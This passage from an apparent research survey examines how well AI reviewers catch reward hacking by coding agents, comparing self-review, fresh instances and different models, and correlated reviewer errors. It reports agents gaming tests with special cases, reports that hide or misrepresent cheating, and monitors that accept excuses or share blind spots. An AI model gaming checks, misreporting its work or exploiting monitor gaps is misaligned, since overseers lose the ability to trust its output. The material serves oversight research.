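Part of the improvement may also come from the prompt. In their published prompt, Deshpande and colleagues ask the model to compare trajectories and identify outliers, which makes little sense when there is only one trajectory, so the prompt could have lowered the scores on single transcripts.

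### When the reviewer's model wrote the hacks

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts in TRACE and was also one of the six reviewers. As a reviewer, it had perfect precision but what Deshpande and colleagues call "extremely poor recall". Perfect precision and a score below 37% imply that it caught about 4% or less of the hacks when reviewing single transcripts, or at most about 11 of 268.

This is what we would expect to see if instances of a model shared a blind spot. Opus 4.5 was instructed to write subtle hacks, and the hacks it produces in response may be the ones another instance overlooks. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision*, similarly suggest that monitors accept an agent's excuses "possibly because agents and monitors are trained similarly". They offer this as a guess, and ImpossibleBench could not test it because both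 of its monitors were Claude models.

TRACE can't test it either. Opus 4.5 may simply be reluctant to accuse anyone, in which case it would miss other models' hacks just as often. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need hacks by at least two models, A and B, and would have both models review all of them. If r(A, B) is the recall of reviewer A on hacks written by B, the cost to A of sharing the author's model is

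[r(B, A) − r(A, A)] − [r(B, B) − r(A, B)]

The first bracket measures how far A falls behind B in recognising A's hacks, and the second measures the same gap for B's hacks. If A is merely cautious, the two gaps are equal and their difference is zero. A shared blind spot would make the difference positive. Opus 4.5 wrote everything in TRACE, so TRACE provides only the first bracket.

Two other results are evidence against a blind spot specific to Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking also scored poorly on these transcripts, although neither had written them. Opus 4.5 also improved by 34 percentage points, more than any other model, when it saw ten transcripts together, so it could evidently recognise many of the hacks it had approved when it saw each transcript alone.

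### Why the benchmarks disagree

The size of the work explains some of the disagreement. In ImpossibleBench, the same monitors with the same prompt had recall more than 20 percentage points lower on multi-file tasks than on single-file ones. EvilGenie's contest programs resemble the single-file tasks, and its judges also did well. The comparison is imperfect because agents may also cheat differently in a large project.

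*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, supports this explanation. It tested six inexpensive models with the same prompt on 5,021 pieces of work from six earlier collections, including TRACE. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.962, meaning it had a 96.2% chance of giving a randomly chosen hack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen piece of honest work, compared with 50% for guessing. But the four strongest models tested on all six collections had recall 25 to 28 percentage points lower on TRACE and MALT, a collection of agent transcripts from METR, than on the other collections. TRACE and MALT contain long transcripts with tool calls, while the others mostly contain short answers. The two also differ from the others in their kinds of hack and in how people labelled them, so length may not be the only cause.

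The same data suggest that TRACE's low scores depend partly on how the researchers posed the question. Quan and colleagues showed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, the MALT and TRACE transcripts one at a time and asked for the probability that each was a hack, without mentioning outliers. It got 82.5% of them right. Even if all its errors were on TRACE, it would have judged about 68% of TRACE correctly, which implies a macro F1 of at least 63%. That is at least as good as GPT-5.2's score when it had a group of transcripts to compare.

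The benchmarks also give reviewers different evidence. EvilGenie's judges saw no transcript, so they never read an agent's excuses. A transcript can contain a confession or a persuasive argument, but it may leave out information the reviewer needs. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model given only the task, the transcript and the outcome missed 65% of hacks.

More capable reviewers often do better. Opus 4 caught more hacks than Sonnet 4, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the weakest judge in EvilGenie, and *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) reports that a more capable monitor was better at telling hacks from honest failures. But Opus 4.5 did badly on TRACE even though it led the other models on coding benchmarks, which surprised Deshpande and colleagues.

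### Newer agents

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used model judges to audit 3,810 passing runs, including some by the newer models Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. A program first searched each transcript for suspicious actions, such as reading the project's version history, where the official solution might still be stored. One judge then classified the run, a second tried to overturn the verdict, and if they disagreed, another model decided.

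Two of the researchers checked the judges by independently labelling 39 runs as legitimate, as cheating, or as unearned passes that involved no cheating. They agreed on 31, and the judges gave the same label to all 31. This is a better result than any in ImpossibleBench or TRACE, but it leaves out the eight runs the researchers disagreed on, which were probably the hardest to label.

On SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, the judges found that Claude Fable 5 had cheated on 73% of the tasks compared and Fable 5.1 on 11%. Fable 5.1 probably did cheat less, because it passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had cheated on 12 of those 13. If Fable 5.1 had only hidden its cheating better, it should have kept passing them. OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. The detected rate fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra, but Astra passed only eight fewer tasks. Astra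 either solved most of the tasks on which Sol had cheated or cheated in ways the judges did not recognise.

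## Is a fresh instance a better judge than the one that did the work?

A fresh instance is generally the better choice for giving a verdict, because models rate work more favourably when it appears in their own part of the conversation. The judges in EvilGenie, ImpossibleBench and TRACE all read finished work in a new conversation, but coding agents often rely on self-review instead.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) named this tendency and measured it in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its main tasks involve faulty patches, unsafe code and risky actions rather than reward hacking, so the bias could be larger or smaller when models judge reward hacks.

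### The same work in three places

Khullar and colleagues asked for ratings in three formats. In the baseline format, the user pastes the work into a new conversation and asks the model to rate it. In the previous-turn format, the work appears as the model's own last reply, and the user asks for a rating as a follow-up. In the same-turn format, the model does the work and rates it in a single reply. The baseline is fresh-instance review if the same model did the work, and the other two formats are self-review. Follow-up questions appeal to developers because they are easy to set up and can save money by reusing computation from the existing conversation.

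In the code correctness test, a model received a bug report from SWE-bench with the relevant files, wrote a patch and rated how likely it was to be correct. The project's own tests then determined whether the patch worked. Khullar and colleagues scored the ratings with AUROC, the measure used in RH-Detect, which here is the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a failing one. These are the results for GPT-5 rating its own patches:

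| Where the patch appeared | AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | About 1 in 100 |
| The model's previous turn | 0.92 | About 8 in 100 |
| The same turn as the rating | 0.89 | About 11 in 100 |

Self-review raised the ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones, which narrowed the gap between their ratings. Subtracting a fixed amount from every self-rating therefore can't correct the bias.

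The researchers also planted comments in the code that posed as instructions from its maintainers and asked for insecure programming. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed, then asked the model whether to approve each one. In one setting, self-review made approval five times as likely. This test is closer to reviewing reward hacks, because the reviewer has to reject something its own model did wrong on purpose rather than find an accidental bug.

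The bias can also reverse a verdict. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 after it had leaked the document itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. An earlier workshop paper, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports a smaller effect. Models forced to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

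Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the harmfulness of code, and found no consistent change in the bias. The bias weakened in some cases, possibly because long reasoning makes the earlier work look less like the model's own.

### Why "you wrote this" changes little

Telling a model that it wrote a patch seems to account for little of the bias. Khullar and colleagues put insecure patches in a new conversation and varied only whether the prompt named the reviewing model as the author, named another model, or gave no author. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Perceived risk fell much more when the patch appeared in the model's own earlier turn.

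A developer can therefore avoid most of this bias by copying the work into a new conversation, without paying for a different model. The developer also has little need to hide that the work came from the same model.

A model might still be lenient towards its own work in a new conversation. A reader commenting on a LessWrong forum summary of *Self-Attribution Bias* proposed a test for this. The test takes two models and compares their average suspicion of each other's work with their average suspicion of their own. The difference between the two averages is half the double difference described in the previous section, with suspicion scores in place of recall, so it also cancels out a model's general caution. Khullar replied with a chart showing little systematic leniency in a new conversation, but clear leniency in the previous-turn format.

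The reader also noticed that most models rated code from GPT-5 slightly below code from GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model. If the ratings were that noisy, they could hide a small remaining bias. So the chart is good evidence that a new conversation removes most of the leniency, but weaker evidence that it removes all of it.

The advantage of a fresh instance may also be smaller in other kinds of review. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found only a small and statistically uncertain advantage in a search for planted errors. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple conversations, so their results may not apply to an agent that has worked for hours and whose early messages have been summarised to save space.

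### Why fixed test sets hide the bias

Developers usually test a reviewer off-policy, on a fixed collection of work that other models or people produced. In an on-policy test, the reviewer judges work that its own model has just produced, as it would when checking itself in real use.

An off-policy test can miss the bias even if it uses the same prompt as the finished product. In this test, the developer inserts another model's patch into the conversation as if the reviewer had written it, then asks for a rating. Claude Sonnet 4 had an AUROC of 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches this way, compared with 0.92 when GPT-5 rated its own. The two reviewers are different models, but GPT-5 also reached 0.99 in a new conversation, so the gap isn't explained by GPT-5 being a poor judge of code. Across the models tested, the bias occurred mostly when the reviewer had written the work.

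Suppose a developer runs an off-policy test, finds that failing patches get an average rating of 3 out of 10, and decides to accept anything rated 5 or higher. If the model then rates its own failing patches two points higher, far more of them will pass than in the test, even though the prompt and threshold are the same.

The bias sometimes appears off-policy too. Khullar and colleagues also wrote 200 computer-use scenarios, including scam emails and fake virus warnings, and presented the risky actions as the model's own. Ratings shifted noticeably even though no model had chosen those actions. An off-policy test can therefore reveal a bias, but failing to find one is little evidence that self-review is unbiased.

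The judges in the previous section's benchmarks read the work as outside material, so their catch rates are relevant to fresh-instance and cross-model review. The same models could well catch less when reviewing their own work.

### Two effects that look similar

Researchers have described two other ways in which models treat their own work differently from others' work, and starting a new conversation doesn't affect both in the same way. Self-preference is a model's tendency to choose its own answer over someone else's. The self-correction blind spot is a model's failure to correct an error in its own reply that it would correct in a user's message.

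| Effect | What researchers compared | Would a new conversation remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attribution bias | Ratings of work in the model's own turn and in a new conversation | Mostly |
| Self-preference | The model's choices between its own answer and another's | No, since the tests already use one |
| Self-correction blind spot | Corrections of the same error in the model's reply and in a user's message | Yes, but only for errors the model can recognise |

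### Self-preference

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave models pairs of news summaries without saying who had written them. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all tended to favour their own. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing better, the models' preference for it grew in proportion.

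This doesn't prove that the preference was unjustified, because a model may favour its own answer when that answer really is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated the two possibilities with maths, knowledge and programming questions that have checkable answers. They defined harmful self-preference as

harmful self-preference = times the judge picks its own wrong answer / times its answer is wrong and the other is right

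Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest judge tested, had a rate of 86% on the maths problems and 73% on the knowledge questions. On programming, the rates for large models ranged from about 50% to 75%. But stronger models were wrong less often. When only one of the two maths answers was right and Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own, it was correct about 97% of the time.

Even a rate of 86% need not reflect favouritism. A model that has solved a problem incorrectly may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and calculated

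excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. In the rerun of the maths test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54% of being the better answer, compared with 34% for other models' wrong answers. That excess of 20 percentage points is based on only 20 problems. For code, the excess was about 10 points.

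The control reversed the result for GPT-4's news summaries. GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries 18 points less than other models' inferior summaries on one set of articles, and 23 points less on the other. GPT-5 labelled which summaries were inferior, so those labels are less certain than the answers to maths problems.

Some models favor their own work, but much less than early estimates suggested. This self-preference matters most when a reviewer chooses between several candidate patches, one of which comes from its own model, because a reviewer that reads a single submission has no alternative to compare it with. Even without self-preference, if one instance misunderstood the task while doing the work, a fresh instance of the same model may misunderstand it too.

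Chen and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues, who used a stricter control, found that such reasoning reduced the preference in some cases and strengthened it in others, particularly for Qwen models.

Labels had more influence in some of these experiments than in the tests of self-attribution bias. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on one set of summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary falsely labelled as their own. The labels made no clear difference on the other set or for Llama 2. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models told they were a different model favoured that model instead, including when they assessed job candidates and proposals for security software. These experiments tested comparisons and assigned identities, while Khullar and colleagues asked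 models to rate one piece of code. Omitting the author's name is still an easy precaution when a reviewer has to choose between submissions.

### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models correct an error they appear to have made. In the simplest case, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the model's reply begins with the answer 3, which Tsui has inserted. The model can then continue its reply. In the matching case, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. Tsui compared how often the model still reached the right answer:

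blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's reply / success rate with the error in the user's message)

A blind spot score of 100% means the model never corrects an error in its own reply, and 0% means it does so as often as when the error is elsewhere. The average across 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often knew enough to correct themselves but did not start to.

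Tsui attributes this to training data, which consists mostly of polished answers and has few examples of someone noticing and correcting a mistake. Training one small model on 5,306 examples that included such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot. One 70-billion-parameter version of Llama solved 91.6% of a set of maths problems when the error was in its own reply and 88.9% when the user supplied it, so its blind-spot score was slightly negative.

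Reasoning had no such consistent effect on self-attribution bias. This may be because the blind spot is a failure to start checking, whereas the reviewers in the self-attribution tests had already been asked for a rating. If so, training a model to correct itself as it works would not be enough to make it an impartial judge of the result.

Tsui inserted the errors, so the 64.5% figure doesn't show how many natural mistakes a fresh instance would catch. Models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected when those errors were moved to the user's message. A direct request for a review might lead to more corrections. But the low rates suggest that many of a model's mistakes would go uncorrected in a new conversation because the model lacks the knowledge to fix them.

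Models also differ greatly in how well they judge their own code. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) examined 262 cases in which a model changed a program's behaviour by mistake while modernising its code. Each model was then asked whether the behaviour in its own cases was unchanged, and the models wrongly approved 83 of the 262 (31.7%). Five of the ten models approved almost none of their own errors, while the other five approved between 20% and 100%. A model's error rate did not predict how well it caught its errors.

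### What the author knows

One advantage of self-review over review by a fresh instance is that the author instance still has the history of the work. That history may help little with an accidental bug, because the author did not notice the mistake. A reward hack is often deliberate, so the author may only need to report what it did.

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on the single-file tasks from ImpossibleBench. The models cheated 55 times, each time by adding a special case to satisfy the altered test. After each run, Ghosh asked the same instance for a final report on what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. In all 55 cases, the instance disclosed the special case in its report. Before the request, Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it in any of their 52 cheats. They had mostly written no visible text at all, so their silence is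 weak evidence that they meant to hide anything.

A separate instance of Sonnet 5.5 also caught all 55 cheats, both when it read the full record and when it read only the final report. Each time, it flagged five of 202 honest runs. Sonnet had written 47 of the 55 cheats, so this is a much larger test of fresh-instance review than the five hacks in EvilGenie. The true miss rate could still be as high as about 7.5%, and these were plain hacks in short programs, which reviewers already catch well.

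Other models have been less forthcoming. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models 20 small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions. The agents had to submit a report with their work. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, but the other five cheated in 467 runs. Two model judges then compared each agent's reasoning with its report.

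| Model | Runs with cheating | Reasoning recognised the conflict | Report explained it clearly | Report misrepresented the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 88% | 18% | 15% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 99% | 36% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 100% | 29% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 100% | 0% | 53% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 100% | 84% | 0% |

Overall, the reasoning showed awareness of the conflict in 97% of these runs, but only 30% of the reports explained it clearly. Many of the others described the special case in neutral terms, such as a "compatibility value", without saying that it broke the specification. Ignorance of the conflict was therefore seldom the reason for the lack of a clear admission. Ghosh's separate request for a report may have drawn out more admissions, but the two experiments used different models, so comparing them can't show how much the request contributed.

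Agents may also be less aware of their own hacks in more complex work. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks and examined 681 runs with reward hacking. In 59.3% of them, the agent's writing identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. In some of the others, the agent may have recognised the hack without writing about it. An agent that recognises a hack may still use it. *Tmax* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to break a cipher by analysis but copied the key from the program's memory. The agent called this "cheating" and submitted the result anyway.

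OpenAI has tried to make models' admissions more reliable by training them to give an honest account of their own conduct (Joglekar et al., 2025, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*). According to a commenter on the paper's LessWrong summary who uses the method, the request for a confession follows the work in the same conversation. Khullar and colleagues found that models go easier on themselves in this previous-turn format.

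Ghosh's request used that format too, yet every cheating instance disclosed what it had done. The results may differ because Ghosh asked for a description of what the agent had changed, while Khullar and colleagues asked for a judgement of how good or how risky the work was. Neither study put both questions to the same instance about the same work, so this explanation is untested.

If it is right, a developer could ask the instance that did the work to describe what it did, then give that account and the work to a fresh instance to judge. The reviewer could use any admission to decide where to look. It should give little weight to a report that admits nothing, because every time Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated, its reasoning showed that it recognised the conflict, but its report never clearly explained it.

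## What does a second reviewer add if it tends to miss the same things?

Even a fresh instance misses some hacks, so a developer might have two reviewers read every submission and reject it if either one objects. Some hacks are harder for every reviewer to notice, so when one reviewer misses a hack, the other is usually more likely to miss it too. If each reviewer misses 40% of hacks, the pair will therefore usually miss more than the 16% (40% of 40%) expected if their misses were independent.

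Suppose half of the hacks are plain, like the sorting function's lookup table, and half are well disguised, and a reviewer misses 10% of the plain ones and 70% of the disguised ones. The average miss rate is still 40%, but two reviewers both miss 1% of the plain hacks and 49% of the disguised ones, or 25% overall.

The first reviewer catches most of the plain hacks, so 87.5% of the hacks it misses are disguised. The second reviewer therefore does worse than expected, missing 62.5% of the remaining hacks. A third reviewer would lower the share of hacks that every reviewer misses to about 17%, compared with 6% if their misses were independent.

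Rejecting work whenever either reviewer objects also raises the false positive rate. Two reviewers that each wrongly flag 2% of honest work could together flag almost 4%. A majority vote among three reviewers would avoid most of these false alarms, but in this example it would miss 2.8% of the plain hacks and 78.4% of the disguised ones, or 40.6% overall, which is slightly more than a single reviewer would miss.

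### The general formulas

Software engineers worked out the general result in the 1980s while studying safety-critical systems that run several programs written by separate teams. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, considered the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, which later writers called the input's difficulty. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same mathematics to people looking for faults in one program, which is closer to code review.

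Let θ be the probability that a reviewer misses a particular hack. For two reviewers drawn from the same source,

P(both miss) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average miss rate, and the variance, Var(θ), measures how much hacks differ in difficulty. In the example, the miss rate for each half of the hacks is 30 percentage points from the average, so the variance is 0.3² = 0.09, and the joint miss rate is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25.

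Variance is never negative, so two reviewers from one source never do better on average than multiplying their miss rates predicts. They match that prediction only if every hack is equally hard to catch. This holds even if the reviewers never communicate and, for any particular hack, a miss by one doesn't change the other's chance of missing it.

The formula fits two instances of one model well, because if they read the same material with the same prompt, they have the same θ for each hack and sample their verdicts independently. In the extreme case, the model always gives the same verdict on the same work, so every θ is either 0 or 1. If the average miss rate is 40%, the variance of θ is then 0.24 and the joint miss rate is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, the same as for one instance, so the second catches nothing the first missed.

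Two different models can find different hacks difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs developed by different methods. For reviewers A and B, their result becomes

P(both miss) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to miss the same hacks, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. The table shows what different second reviewers would add to reviewer A from the example.

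| Second reviewer | Misses of plain hacks | Misses of disguised hacks | Average miss rate | Covariance | Joint miss rate with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another instance of A | 10% | 70% | 40% | 0.09 | 25% |
| A model with similar difficulties | 20% | 60% | 40% | 0.06 | 22% |
| A model that finds all hacks equally hard | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 | 16% |
| A model with opposite difficulties | 70% | 10% | 40% | −0.09 | 7% |
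| A weaker model | 50% | 70% | 60% | 0.03 | 27% |

The weaker model's misses overlap less with A's than another instance's would, but it is the worst choice in the table because it misses so much reward hacking. A developer therefore can't choose a second reviewer only by how little its misses overlap with the first reviewer's.

A mixed pair, with one reviewer from model A and one from model B, has a miss rate no higher than the average of the miss rates for two A's and two B's. This is because (θA − θB)² is at least zero for any hack, so θA × θB is at most the average of θA² and θB². If two A's do as well as two B's, a mixed pair does at least as well as either, and better if the models differ in which hacks they tend to miss.

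Ideally, the two reviewers' misses would have negative covariance, meaning the second would tend to do better on the hacks the first is more likely to miss. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify assuming this in a real project, so developers have to measure the covariance.

### Combining different methods

Covariance is sometimes negative when people look for faults in different ways. In an experiment that Littlewood and colleagues analysed in 2000, 27 computer science students read two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults, and 36 others tested them. The researchers used the share of students who missed each fault to calculate how many faults a typical pair would miss.

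| Pair | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 18.1% | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 23.3% | 30.6% |
| One reader and one tester | 20.6% | 18.9% |

Testers missed 48.3% of faults on average, compared with 42.6% for readers. Replacing one of two readers with a tester still helped, because the two groups tended to miss different faults. Readers missed 70% of the faults involving train route labels, while testers missed 29%. On the other faults, readers missed 33% and testers missed 55%.

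The covariance was clearly negative for one program and slightly positive for the other, although the mixed pair did best on both. With only 16 faults, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. But the students had all received the same basic training, so much of the benefit probably came from the method rather than from differences between them. A developer could try something similar with two instances of one model, asking one to read the code and the other to test it.

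### Programs that failed together

The best-known test of independence involved programs rather than reviewers. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of them agree on. The method dates from 1978, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes renewed interest in it now that language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

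Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program to determine from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss their work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

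The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Instead, they did so on 1,255 inputs, and on two of these, eight programs failed at once. The difference between the expected and actual counts was about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be due to chance.

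Some of the programmers made the same conceptual mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They checked whether the angle formed by the points was 0 degrees but forgot that it could also be 180. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests might catch unusual mistakes more easily, leaving mostly the common ones. The hacks that remain after a first review could likewise be mostly the ones that are hard to catch.

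Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment's program was too small, its development process too casual and its testing inadequate. They also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They also pointed out that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They wrote that the UCLA researchers had not reported the analysis needed to test independence.

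This is one side's account of the dispute, but a later experiment supported its main point. A NASA-led team that included John Kelly, one of the critics, tested 20 programs from four universities and also found that failures were not independent. In 2001, Littlewood and colleagues called the assumption of independence untenable.

Knight and Leveson still found that extra programs helped. Across every possible group of three, a majority vote was on average about ten times as reliable as a single program, though some groups were less reliable than some single programs. Voting helped because on most inputs where one program failed, most of the others succeeded. A majority vote can't catch a hack that most reviewers miss, as in the earlier example.

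### How similar are language models' errors?

Language models also make many of the same errors, even when different companies developed them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choices |
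|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture, but the overlap remained even between models that differed in both. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

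More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for which company made each model. Better models may be acquiring the same blind spots. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, since two accurate models would often agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. And because some wrong options are more tempting than others, models can agree more often than random choice would predict without sharing a flaw. For a developer choosing a second reviewer, though, it makes little difference whether two models share a flaw or face the same tempting mistake.

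The 60% figure from Kim and colleagues is how often two models chose the same wrong answer, counting only questions that both got wrong. A reviewer judging a hack can err only by approving it, so two reviewers that both err always agree. The important number is how often both err, which the 60% figure doesn't measure.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that comes closer, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they were equally accurate but independent. For questions with n options,

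expected agreement = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) / (n − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here p1 and p2 are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer. The observed agreement is the probability that the models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. If two models each give the correct answer an average probability of 60% on four-option questions, they should agree about 41% of the time. If they actually agree 70% of the time, their CAPA is 0.49.

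CAPA is useful here because it can be converted into a joint miss rate. Suppose two reviewers judge a set of known hacks and either flag or approve each one. If their miss rates are m1 and m2, the formula for CAPA can be rearranged to give

P(both miss) = m1 × m2 + CAPA × (m1 + m2 − 2 × m1 × m2) / 2

If two reviewers each miss 40% of reward hacks, they both miss 16% + 24% × CAPA of them, where the second term is the extra overlap that the covariance measures. A CAPA of 0.5 would give 28%. A CAPA score from exam questions can't simply be used here, because the two models' misses may overlap more or less when they review code.

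Goel and colleagues found that CAPA tends to increase as models become more capable. Better models can still make review more reliable, even if a second reviewer adds less. Suppose two older models each miss 40% of hacks and have a CAPA of 0.2, while two newer models each miss 20% and have a CAPA of 0.6. About 21% of hacks get past both older models, and about 14% get past both newer ones. But the second older model catches nearly half of the hacks the first one missed, while the second newer model catches only about a third of what its partner missed.

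The researchers also tested how similarity affects judging. Nine models judged answers from 39 models to thousands of difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, getting 51% correct compared with Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, similarity and score were still correlated, at 0.35 to 0.65.

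When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others, that model overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted any wrong answer that matched its own. Shared errors can therefore let bad work through even without self-preference. This matters less for a deliberate hack, because the author may have had no misunderstanding for the reviewer to share.

### What agreement between reviewers reveals

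Deshpande and colleagues measured how much reviewers agree about reward hacks on TRACE, the benchmark of model-written hacks. They compared the verdicts of the three best reviewers, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking, and compared three runs of each model with one another.

| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Three different models | 90.9% | 0.81 |
| Three runs of the same model, on average | 90.1% | 0.80 |

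Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement between judges:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa has the same form as CAPA, but its chance agreement depends on how often each reviewer flags work, not on how often the reviewer is right. A high kappa could therefore come from two excellent reviewers or from two poor ones who make the same mistakes. The table shows two hypothetical pairs of reviewers judging a set in which half of the submissions are hacks.

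| | Accurate pair | Pair with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer's miss rate | 5% | 40% |
| Each reviewer's false positive rate | 5% | 0% |
| Agreement | 90.5% | 92% |
| Kappa | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Joint miss rate | 0.25% | 32% |

The accurate pair has the same kappa as the pair that misses mostly the same hacks, even though the accurate pair's errors are completely independent. So the TRACE figures can't show how many hacks the models jointly missed, and Deshpande and colleagues don't report that number separately.

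Agreement is more informative when combined with a measure of accuracy. Two reviewers giving yes-or-no verdicts disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so if they are often wrong but seldom disagree, they must usually be wrong on the same transcripts. GPT-5.2's best score on TRACE, a macro F1 of 63%, implies that at least 32% of its verdicts were wrong. Two reviewers with that error rate who disagreed on 9.1% of transcripts would both be wrong on about 27%, compared with about 10% if their errors were independent. If the agreement figures and the scores come from the same verdicts, the models share most of their errors, and a second reviewer would correct few of the first one's mistakes.

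The two kappas are similar, which also suggests that a different model would have added little more than another run of the same one. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the cross-model figure covers only the three best models. TRACE's runs also used different random groupings of transcripts, so repeated runs may have disagreed partly because the model had different examples to compare.

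Agreement between repeated runs also varied with the kind of hack. Runs always agreed on hacks that targeted specific test cases, like the sorting function, and on those that abused the agent's tools. They agreed only 57% of the time on hacks that manipulated how the program ran, and 70% of the time on those that manipulated coding style. Another instance has some chance of correcting a miss when verdicts vary, but almost none when they are always the same. Perfect agreement also doesn't mean the verdicts were right, since tool abuse was among the kinds of hack that models described least accurately.

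## Does a different model catch more than another copy of the same one?

A different model usually catches more if it is also a better reviewer. If it is weaker, another copy of the author's model is often the better choice. It is harder to tell whether using a different model helps by itself, because most experiments that change the reviewer's model also change the reviewer's ability. The best evidence that it does help concerns ordinary mistakes, and the few results on reward hacks don't settle the question.

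### A search for planted errors

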